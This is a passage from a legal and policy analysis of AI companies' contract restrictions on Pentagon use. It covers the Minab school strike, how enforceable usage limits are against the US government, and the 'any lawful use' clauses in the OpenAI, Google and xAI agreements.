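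Within two weeks, the *New York Times* reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Futurism, summarising the report, says officers at Central Command had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing a later *Los Angeles Times* report, says American intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike, partly because their computer systems did not exchange information.

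Other checks might have caught the mistake. According to Semafor, public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer could have noticed these changes by comparing recent images with older ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

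Members of Congress wrote to ask whether Maven had picked the school. Investigators also examined whether an AI model or another data program was to blame, according to the *Times*. Anonymous sources told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were at fault, and officials told the *Times* that the strike was ultimately "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI. The officials said this before the investigation had finished, and AI could still have contributed to an error for which people were responsible.

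AI could have contributed in several ways. Claude might have marked the building as a point of interest based on the same old classification. Maven might have passed that classification to the officers who set the coordinates. Or AI might not have touched the school's file, but software had made the campaign so fast that nobody compared photographs. None of these possibilities has been established, and the outdated data would have been dangerous even without AI.

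The Pentagon's full findings on the Iran school strike would help, but by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published them (Associated Press, 2026). A US official told the news agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, says that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

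The pressure did not work quickly. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By that account, the report had been nearly finished for months.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its checks on targets and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. If the report is accurate, the military responded to a strike that raised fears about AI partly by using more AI. Software might do well at the tedious work of comparing old and new satellite images of thousands of sites, and such a comparison could have saved lives in this case.

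### How little the two restrictions cover

Bloomberg asked Amodei in June about Claude's reported role in targeting. He said Anthropic did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike, but that any such use would not have violated the company's restrictions.

That answer is probably correct as a reading of the terms, though it sounds callous given the number of children killed. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and according to the available accounts, officers set the coordinates for this strike. Its other ban covers mass surveillance of Americans and doesn't protect people in Iran. A model could suggest a school as a target because of bad data, and an officer could approve the strike, without violating either restriction.

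The ban on autonomous warfare requires a person to make the decision, but it does not require that person to have current information or enough time to think. Anthropic's terms also let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, which includes much of the work of finding targets. Most of what worries people about AI in the Iran war, such as the pace of the strikes and the quality of the data, therefore fell outside these limits.

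Anthropic might reply that it never set out to regulate all of warfare. It set limits on two uses where it thought the model was unreliable or the law inadequate, and left the rest to the government. This is partly reasonable, because a company that tried to set standards for every strike would need to know far more about each operation than Anthropic did, and would find it much harder to deny that it wanted a veto. But Anthropic's limits did not protect foreign civilians from careless targeting, although a reader who hears that a company has "red lines" for military AI might easily assume that they did.

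### Scoring the limits

The table shows which of the five effects from the start of this discussion each relevant instrument had. It includes only effects on military use in these two operations and the months that followed.

| Instrument | Prevented a use? | Delayed it? | Made it worse or costlier? | Exposed it? | Gave a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two restrictions | No known case | No known case | Indirectly, by starting the dispute that led to the migration | The terms became public; the uses mostly did not | None for people harmed |
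| The ban and designations | Ended most or all Pentagon use of Claude, but not AI targeting | No, because of the transition period | Months of migration; effect on quality unknown | Lawsuits produced emails and memos | None for people harmed |
| Claude Gov's technical safeguards | No known case | No known case | Unknown | No, because Anthropic could not read the risk scores | None |
| Anthropic's published principles | No | No | No | Only by drawing attention to the subject | None |
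| Central Command's targeting checks | Failed at Minab | Possibly, after the later tightening | Possibly | An internal inquiry, unpublished as of mid-October | None announced |

Even after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could have avoided the migration costs by keeping Claude on the existing terms, and Amodei had offered to help with a change of supplier. The government chose the more expensive option because it objected to the terms. A company's limit can still impose such costs, but only on a customer that would rather pay them than accept the limit.

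The entries on prevention are the least certain. If an officer considered letting Claude run a weapon without supervision but gave up the idea after reading the terms, probably nobody outside the chain of command would hear of it. In late February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. If that was true, the restrictions had little to prevent, but the Pentagon still refused to keep them in the contract. Vincent reports that seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, complained in a court brief in October that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance. Without better evidence of what the Pentagon would otherwise have done, it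 is impossible to tell whether the restrictions prevented anything.

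## Can a company enforce a contract limit against a government?

If the Pentagon had broken one of Anthropic's two restrictions, Anthropic might eventually have won some money, but it would have had almost no chance of getting an American court to order the military to stop. Courts hold the United States to its contracts mostly by making it pay for breaking them. How a supplier can seek that money depends on what kind of agreement it signed, and with whom.

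### Two kinds of agreement

Most federal purchasing uses procurement contracts, which follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and contain standard clauses on payment, disputes and termination. The frontier AI agreements of 2025 were instead "other transactions", which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2017) defines as agreements other than procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Only certain agencies can make other transactions, and the Pentagon uses them mainly for research and prototypes.

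AI companies tend to like such agreements. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they preferred flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements and regulations that don't exist in the commercial market.

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced the 2025 agreements as "contract awards", but they were prototype other transactions, according to the official notices in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) and, for OpenAI, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1% of the announced $200 million. Walking away from one of these agreements would have cost either side much less than the $200 million figure implies.

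A company with more freedom to negotiate its agreement has a weaker route to court. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a company with a procurement contract can submit a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government. It can then challenge the officer's decision before a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. It can also use this process to ask for a ruling on what a term means, which might be more useful to an AI developer than damages.

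The Act does not cover other transactions, so a company with one has to rely on the Tucker Act of 1887, which allows suits on "any express or implied contract with the United States". In 2017, the Claims Court for the first time allowed a damages claim for breach of an other transaction to proceed, in a suit by Spectre Corporation against NASA over pressure sensors. The precedent is weak because neither side had disputed that the agreement was a contract. Spectre wanted more than $47 million, most of it anticipated profit. The court rejected the claim in August 2025, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025) records that the parties agreed to drop the appeal that December, which ended about nine years of litigation with no damages for Spectre.

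According to a summary on JD Supra, government lawyers argued in one dispute that the Claims Court could not review other transaction agreements, and that it was "conceivable" that no court could. In *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, McDowell calls disputes over performance a "jurisdictional black hole" and proposes requiring these agreements to include a clause that provides for money damages.

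The law on challenging how an agency awards these agreements is just as unsettled. In 2019, the Court of Federal Claims ruled that it had no jurisdiction over SpaceX's protest, as Jones Day's *Court of Federal Claims Finds No Jurisdiction Over SpaceX's OTA Protest* (2019) describes. In a 2025 case brought by Raytheon, the same court called itself the "de facto forum" for such protests, at least until Congress or the appeals court settles the matter.

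### Which licence terms bind the government

The government buys commercial software under the vendor's standard licence by default, but only if the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. A usage policy incorporated into a contract has to meet the same tests. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes one example, the military addendum to Anthropic's usage policy. An official with authority to make contracts also has to accept such terms, and a soldier who clicks "I agree" on a screen generally lacks that authority.

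Some common licence terms are void against the government. Officials cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated, so a clause requiring an agency to cover the vendor's legal losses has no effect. Under a rule the General Services Administration finalised in 2018, its standard clause also strikes out terms that apply state law and most terms that require binding arbitration, and it stops vendors from making material changes to their terms without the government's agreement. A vendor that suspects a breach cannot suspend the government's rights. It has to bring a claim and keep supplying the software in the meantime.

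None of these rules voids a ban on a particular use, because such a ban commits no public money and need not conflict with any statute. Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore probably valid terms. Other parts of a contract could still override them, because in the standard commercial form the description of what the government is buying takes precedence over the licence. If that description includes autonomous targeting, a licence forbidding it may not help the vendor much.

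### Selling through another company

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's "platform partners" agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy. It is unclear whether the partners' own contracts with the Pentagon repeated the restrictions. If they did not, the Pentagon had not promised to follow the restrictions on those platforms, and if soldiers violated them, only the partner could be in breach.

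A subcontractor normally cannot sue the government for breach, because the two have no contract with each other. It can try to show that it was an intended beneficiary of the main contract, but this is difficult. Fox Logistics and Construction Co.'s *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) includes a ruling in one such case. Fox worked on an air base in Afghanistan for a prime contractor that went bankrupt, and said the contractor owed it more than $3 million. The Air Force had known about the missed payments and had agreed to a plan under which it would monitor the contractor's account. The Claims Court still found that Fox had no implied contract with the Air Force and was not an intended beneficiary of the plan. In June 2026, the appeals court left open whether Fox was an intended beneficiary, but ruled against it because the Air Force had done everything it promised.

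A prime contractor can bring a claim on a subcontractor's behalf. A headline from Pub K Group's *COFC Attempts to "Break the Sisyphean Cycle" of Its Jurisdiction* reports a recent case that survived because the prime contractor had done so. But a prime contractor that does a lot of business with the Pentagon has little incentive to accuse it of misusing another company's model.

Subcontractors also have little ability to challenge the purchase itself. Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States* describes a 2025 ruling that only actual or prospective bidders may protest. The case concerned an intelligence agency's contract for computer-vision AI.

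The developer could instead sue its partner in an ordinary court for breaking their agreement. A judge could in principle order the partner, a private company, to stop supplying the model. But the partner might reply that it has no control over how soldiers use the model, and the government could intervene to keep the evidence secret.

### Why courts award money and not an order to stop

Under the rule of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented through statutes that each allow only certain kinds of relief. In an ordinary contract case, the Tucker Act lets a court award money and issue a few minor orders that accompany a money judgment. The Claims Court can issue injunctions in disputes over the award of a contract, but it can't use them to make an agency keep its promises after the award.

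Federal district courts can stop agencies from acting unlawfully under the Administrative Procedure Act. But they generally refuse to hear claims that are essentially about a contract, because the Tucker Act provides for those and limits the relief. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court let the Education Department stop paying certain teacher-training grants, reasoning that the dispute probably belonged in the Claims Court. An AI company's case would differ if it wanted the army to stop doing something and was not asking for payment, but its right to object would still come from the contract, which usually sends a case to the Claims Court. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion in a district court because its complaint there rested on the Constitution and on statutes.

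Money is a poor substitute for compliance with a limit on military use. Contract damages are supposed to put the supplier where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. If the Pentagon pays the usual fee but uses a model to run a weapon in breach of its contract, the supplier earns the same amount as if the Pentagon had used the model to summarise memos. The supplier could claim that it lost customers or staff because of the news, but courts often reject such losses as too speculative. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but a court will not enforce one that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss.

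### The Navy's 429,000 copies

Copyright avoids some of these problems because a copyright owner can sue an infringer without having a contract with it. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets owners of patents and copyrights sue the United States for using their work without permission, but only in the Court of Federal Claims and only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute also covers contractors who infringe with the government's consent, so an owner cannot get an injunction against the prime contractor instead.

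The best-known software case involved Bitmanagement, a small German company that made a program for viewing three-dimensional models. The US Navy bought the program through a reseller. From 2012 a "floating" licence let the Navy install it on as many computers as it liked, but only 20 people could use it at once, and the Navy agreed to enforce that cap with tracking software called Flexera. The next year the Navy began to deploy the program widely, eventually to more than 429,000 computers. Flexera did not work as intended and never limited the number of users.

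Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and at first lost. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Claims Court, revived the case. According to Justia's summary in *Bitmanagement Software GMBH v. United States* (2021), the court found that the Navy had an implied licence to copy the program on condition that it tracked the users. The Navy had not done so, and the court therefore held that the copying was infringement.

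In its suit against the United States, Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies of its software, or $85,913,400 in total. The trial court awarded it $154,400, about 36 cents per copy, plus an allowance for delay. The court based the award on its estimate of what the two sides would have agreed to in 2013, which was 597 individual licences at $200 each and 100 floating licences at $350 each. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), eight and a half years after the company sued.

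The outcome was partly justified, since few people seem to have opened the program and Bitmanagement insisted on payment per copy instead of offering the court another way to value its loss. But the court had to estimate usage from incomplete records, because the Navy produced no logs for the first year and had never tracked use outside one platform. One lesson in *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga* (Wilson, 2025) is that software companies need to make sure they can enforce the terms they negotiate.

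A more recent case is closer to an AI developer's situation. In 2013, a company called 4DD licensed medical-records software to the Pentagon, again through a reseller. The software could monitor copying, but turning this feature on would have created a security risk on the government's networks, so the government agreed to monitor its own copying. The government's lead contractor then made thousands of unauthorised copies. While 4DD and the government were negotiating payment for the extra copies, an official ordered staff to delete every copy at a secure test centre.

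In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), 4DD sought more than $5 billion from the government, and the trial court awarded $12.7 million. The trial court also found that the government had destroyed evidence, intentionally or negligently, and imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit sent the $12.7 million award back for recalculation. It also ruled out extra damages for wilful infringement, because the governing statute is rooted in eminent domain, the government's power to take private property if it pays for it.

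The central difficulty with § 1498, for a company that wants to forbid a use, is that it makes infringement by the government, in the Federal Circuit's words, "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". Even if a developer would refuse to license its model for autonomous killing at any price, a judge would only decide how much the government should have paid. If the army already has a copy of the model, it could break the ban and, in effect, buy permission years later.

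The developer might not even have a copyright claim. In the Navy case, the tracking requirement was a condition of permission to copy. A ban on autonomous warfare might be only a promise about how to behave, and breaking such a promise is a matter for contract law. Another federal appeals court made this distinction in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute about cheating software in an online game. It held that breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the term protects one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A lawyer could draft the ban as a condition, but it is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

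### The government's defences

The government can end a procurement contract at will, a power known as termination for convenience. It then pays for the work already done and for reasonable closing costs, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make. The main limits on this power are the bans on bad faith and abuse of discretion, which have some force. According to another headline from Pub K Group, the Claims Court recently allowed contractors of USAID, the foreign aid agency, to proceed with a claim that the government had cancelled their contracts en masse in bad faith. Even so, a supplier that accuses the army of breaking a restriction risks lawfully losing its contract before anyone rules on the accusation.

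Another defence is the sovereign acts doctrine. The government usually does not have to pay when a general rule it makes for the public good happens to interfere with one of its own contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department and lost money when a government embargo delayed the shipment. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the embargo applied to everyone.

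If Congress suspended all private restrictions on military AI for the length of a war, government lawyers would invoke the sovereign acts doctrine. Suppliers would cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which several justices refused to apply that doctrine to a law whose substantial effect was to release the government from its own promises. The suppliers would have a decent argument for damages, but the suspension would stay in force while they made it.

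Secrecy may be the most serious obstacle. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of a department can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The privilege is not automatic, and courts do hear some classified disputes with cleared lawyers. But in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), secrecy prevented the courts from resolving a contract dispute. The Pentagon had cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft, and the manufacturers blamed the Pentagon for withholding information about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court did not let the manufacturers recover any more money or the government reclaim what it had already paid. A similar ruling in an AI dispute would leave the army with the model and the supplier without a remedy.

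### A suspected breach in wartime

Suppose a developer's model runs on a classified network inside a defence contractor's targeting software. The developer's agreement with the contractor forbids using the model to select and attack targets without human review. The contractor's agreement with the army repeats the ban, though many developers could not count on that. Three weeks into a war, one of the contractor's engineers notices that a drone unit has set the approval step to pass automatically.

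The engineer probably cannot tell the developer, because the configuration is classified and passing it to someone without clearance could be a crime. The engineer can go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but neither has to inform the developer. If the developer employs cleared staff, they might learn of the problem but be unable to explain it to their chief executive. Most likely, the developer will hear a rumour or read an anonymous report in a newspaper months later, if it learns of the problem at all.

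Suppose the developer does hear of a possible violation and asks the army about it, despite the trouble that an executive's question caused Anthropic. The army replies that a commander approves the list of targets every morning, and that it counts this as human review. The developer thinks the ban requires review of each attack. It also cannot check whether the army's account is true, because the army holds the logs.

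The developer now asks the contractor to make a formal claim. If the contractor agrees, the contracting officer may take two months or more to decide it, and the contractor usually has to keep working in the meantime. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in procurement contracts requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is over. Commercial contracts rarely have a similar requirement. Stopping work would probably put the contractor in breach, even if it turned out to be right about the drone unit.

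The developer might try to end its licence instead, but the model is on the army's computers and would still work. If the unit keeps using it, the developer may have a claim for compensation under § 1498. The developer can also withhold the next version, which matters more in a longer war.

When the developer finally sues, a district court will probably send the case to the Claims Court, which can't order the unit to restore the approval step. The government may then invoke the state secrets privilege. If the case continues, the developer has to prove a loss using whatever records survive. It is very unlikely to win, and even then it would receive only a modest sum after the war. The families of people the drones killed by mistake would get nothing under the contract, because those people were not parties to it.

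The claim can fail at any of these points, but discovery matters most because everything else depends on it. Better drafting could also do the most good there. A contract could require logs that the unit cannot alter, give a cleared outside auditor access to them, and make a named officer certify each month that the approval step is working. An other transaction agreement could add a disputes panel that reports in days, since the parties can write their own procedure. None of this would give a court the power to stop the unit, but someone outside the unit would at least know what was happening while there was still time to object.

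### What a contract can do without a lawsuit

The best reply to the gloomy account above is that most people keep most of their contracts without being sued. Officials do not normally read a contract to find terms they could break without consequences. Their lawyers tell them what they agreed to, and can cite a written ban when a commander wants to ignore it. An inspector general can also use the ban to judge what happened.

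The Anthropic dispute offers some evidence of this. Emil Michael complained about having to call the company for an exception, which suggests he expected officers to obey the ban. He would have had little reason to complain about the call if he planned to break the ban quietly.

A company can also get money far faster by negotiating than by suing, but if the government counts its own use, the settlement depends on that count being accurate. 4DD learned in February 2014 that the government had exceeded its licence, and by March 2015 it had an agreement for about $1.7 million. It sued that August, and eleven years later the case still had no final figure. The settlement relied on the government's count of 168 excess processor licences, but the trial court later put the excess at 290,334.

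A supplier's strongest threat is probably to refuse to renew. A frontier model goes out of date within months, so an army that keeps its old copy soon falls behind one that still gets new versions. The threat is weaker if rivals offer something as good on easier terms, or if the army can improve the model without its maker. The Pentagon is working on the second of these. According to Trope, in its August 2025 guidance on AI programmes it advises officials to plan for the intellectual property rights they need to maintain and upgrade these systems. Depending on what officials negotiate, those rights could allow the Pentagon to do this work without the original contractor.

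Suppliers also risk their reputation with other government buyers. Officials report at least once a year on each contractor's performance, and other officials read those reports when choosing whom to hire. Trope suggests that Google would have had this in mind in 2018, when employees wanted it to abandon a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google finished the work and did not seek to renew the contract. A company that stops work because it suspects the government of a breach can expect the next buyer to read about it, possibly in a report written by the office it accused.

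## What does an "any lawful use" clause still forbid?

An "any lawful use" clause on its own forbids only what the law already forbids. A supplier can enforce only the promises it obtained, and since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried to make as few as possible. But some contracts signed in 2026 add other wording to the clause, and some of it matters.

### Hegseth's memorandum

Hegseth ordered the clause in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, dated 9 January. In a section clarifying "Responsible AI", he wrote that the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

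Since 2020 the Pentagon had used "responsible AI" to mean a set of ethical principles. Among other things, staff were supposed to understand how a system worked and be able to switch it off if it did something unintended. Hegseth's version covers objectivity and freedom from suppliers' restrictions but does not mention accidents or civilians. He did not repeal the older principles, but he told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo.

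Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements not set by statute and may matter more in practice. He listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave as intended. Much of what limits military AI in the United States is policy rather than statute, so a contract that permits every lawful use can become more permissive whenever officials waive or rewrite a policy, without any change to the contract itself.

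The Pentagon has since issued model contract wording for the part about ideology. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes templates of 20 October that help purchasing officials demand "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from language models. The templates he describes do not cover lawful use. The public knows the "any lawful use" clause mostly from one supplier's blog post and leaks about another's contract.

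### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published the blog post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, a day after reaching its deal for classified networks. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A similar rule covers other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. Intelligence staff handling private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", a phrase that is hard to parse.

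After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their contract on 2 March. The first bars anyone, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also says it was assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract wording it published does not include that assurance.

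Google's terms are less certain because the full contract is classified. In April the company gave the Pentagon classified access to its Gemini models by amending an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* traces the reported terms to the news site The Information and an anonymous source within Google. By that account, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and the two sides agree that it should not support mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Tom's Hardware reports that the contract denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help change its safety settings and filters when the government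 asks.

If "without appropriate human oversight" applies to both halves of that sentence, Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervises it. A Google spokesperson used nearly the same construction in public, so the wording is probably not an accident of the leak. "Should" is also weak for a contract, since lawyers normally write "shall" or "must" to create a duty. A researcher at Google DeepMind, quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

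xAI's wording is not public. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's, but "similar" may hide a good deal, since Axios describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Uses allowed by its military usage policy | Mass surveillance banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Anthropic could not see or block requests |
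| OpenAI, as amended in March | All lawful purposes | Intentional surveillance banned, including with purchased data | Banned only where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not", perhaps only if nobody oversees it | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must make changes on request |
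| xAI, as reported | Similar to Google's | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Civilian agencies nearly got a stricter rule than the Pentagon's. The General Services Administration's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published in March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so they could apparently have kept refusals learned in training, but they would have had to remove any separate filter that enforced company policy.

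After industry complaints, GSA removed both provisions in June. The revised licence covered only the purposes and work defined in each contract or order, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not mention either provision returning. The final clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier that wants to limit a civilian agency's use should therefore probably write the limit into the description of the work, because the clause could override a usage policy on the supplier's website.

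### Did OpenAI get what Anthropic was refused?

OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and that its contract "provides better guarantees and more responsible safeguards than earlier agreements". Its main argument is that it runs the model and its filters itself, while Anthropic relied on a usage policy. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach such a deal.

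Critics think OpenAI accepted the phrase Anthropic had refused, then listed laws the Pentagon already had to obey. The Decoder found "plenty of wiggle room" in "all lawful use". Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (October 2026) that the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic's rivals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

The critics are mostly right about weapons, where OpenAI's contract allows whatever Pentagon policy allows. They are less right about surveillance since the March amendment, which forbids the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system with purchased personal data to track Americans, even though buying such data is often legal. Two days after that amendment, Michael told Amodei that their own draft was "very close". Perhaps by then the Pentagon was offering OpenAI and Anthropic nearly the same terms on surveillance, and the public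 quarrel mattered more than the text.

### What a promise to obey the law adds

Even a clause that only repeats the law is useful because it makes illegal use a breach of contract, which gives the supplier a reason to object that it would not otherwise have. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Termination may take longer than this suggests if OpenAI, like the contractors Trope describes, has to keep working during a dispute.

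A supplier might also want protection against a change in the law. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon would have to keep to current standards even if it later relaxed them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" in the published text. Those words don't clearly hold the Pentagon to the current version of the most important rule, although two parties can agree to keep following a rule after its author repeals it.

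The ban in OpenAI's contract on directing autonomous weapons applies where "Department policy requires human control". That sentence gives no date for the policy, so it most naturally means the policy in force when someone uses the weapon. The contract dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023, but only in the next sentence, which is about testing. The statutes it names have years in their titles, but nobody would read a reference to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 as excluding nearly five decades of amendments.

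So if Hegseth replaced the directive with one that required no human control, OpenAI could probably insist on the 2023 testing standard but would struggle to insist on a human decision. The testing standard is useful when a board is looking for requirements to waive, but it is less than OpenAI told the public it had, unless an unpublished part of the contract provides more. A safer contract would attach the 2023 directive and state that its requirements for human judgment apply for as long as the contract lasts.

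What an "any lawful use" clause forbids also depends on who decides what is lawful. During an operation, that will usually be the government's own lawyers, and their view can stand for years before a court corrects it. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act. Government lawyers thought this was legal, and so did the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised it. Before 2013, a company supplying software for the programme under an "any lawful use" clause would have had very little basis for objecting, even if it had understood what the agency was doing.

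A supplier may never learn of a breach. OpenAI's published wording does not require the Pentagon to report one. The civilian clause instead requires contractors to report to the government. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, they must notify it within 72 hours of a material violation, and Will reports a seven-day deadline for telling it about changes that materially weaken a model's guardrails.

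GSA's privacy rules could also make it harder for a supplier to check whether an agency has broken its promises. The March draft allowed a supplier's staff to view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and Pullin and colleagues say that limits on human access survived in the June version. These limits are a sensible way to protect government secrets, but they would also apply to staff looking for misuse.

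### Example: location data bought from a broker

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the data to advertisers and governments. American law places few limits on these purchases.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records rather than bought them. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought location data, including data from phones in the United States, and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for these purchases.

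The other authorities named in OpenAI's contract do not generally stop the government from buying Americans' data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires court orders for wiretaps and some other kinds of collection, but not generally for buying data from a broker. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under rules approved by the attorney general, and the Pentagon's rules count information that the public can buy as publicly available. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

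Suppose an analyst at a military command buys a year of location data from millions of American phones. The analyst asks a model to find people who often pass a certain naval base and have recently travelled to China.

Anthropic's restriction would probably forbid this, because searching millions of Americans' movements for suspects is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading, even if the analyst has a respectable reason. Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the analyst could go ahead if the command's lawyers approved, and they would have decent arguments for approving. OpenAI's original wording would have added little protection. The search has a foreign intelligence purpose and follows the Pentagon's procedures, so a government lawyer could say that the monitoring was not "unconstrained".

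The March amendment makes the lawyer's job much harder because it mentions purchased data. The lawyer could argue, weakly, that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that was already illegal. The reference to purchased data would then add almost nothing to the contract, and courts try to read contracts so that every term has some effect. A better argument is that the surveillance was not intentional, because the analyst was looking for foreign agents and swept in other Americans only incidentally. Intelligence law has long distinguished between targeting people and collecting their data by accident. OpenAI would still have the better case, because the analyst knows that nearly all the phones belong to Americans and is deliberately searching their movements.

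OpenAI's amended text is broader than Anthropic's in one respect. It does not contain the word "mass", so it also seems to forbid using the model to follow a single American. But under Google's reported terms, the analyst could say that a person oversaw the search throughout, which might be enough to comply.

### Example: a weapon that chooses its own targets

Suppose an army wants to send a group of drones against an armoured column. Its officers expect jamming to cut the drones' radio links, so software will choose which vehicles to hit and nobody will approve the individual attacks.

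Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would rule out using Claude for this, even if the weapon had performed well in tests and the attack was lawful. A bare "any lawful use" clause would allow it if the weapon had passed the Pentagon's reviews and the attack complied with the law of war. No American statute prohibits such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person must approve every target.

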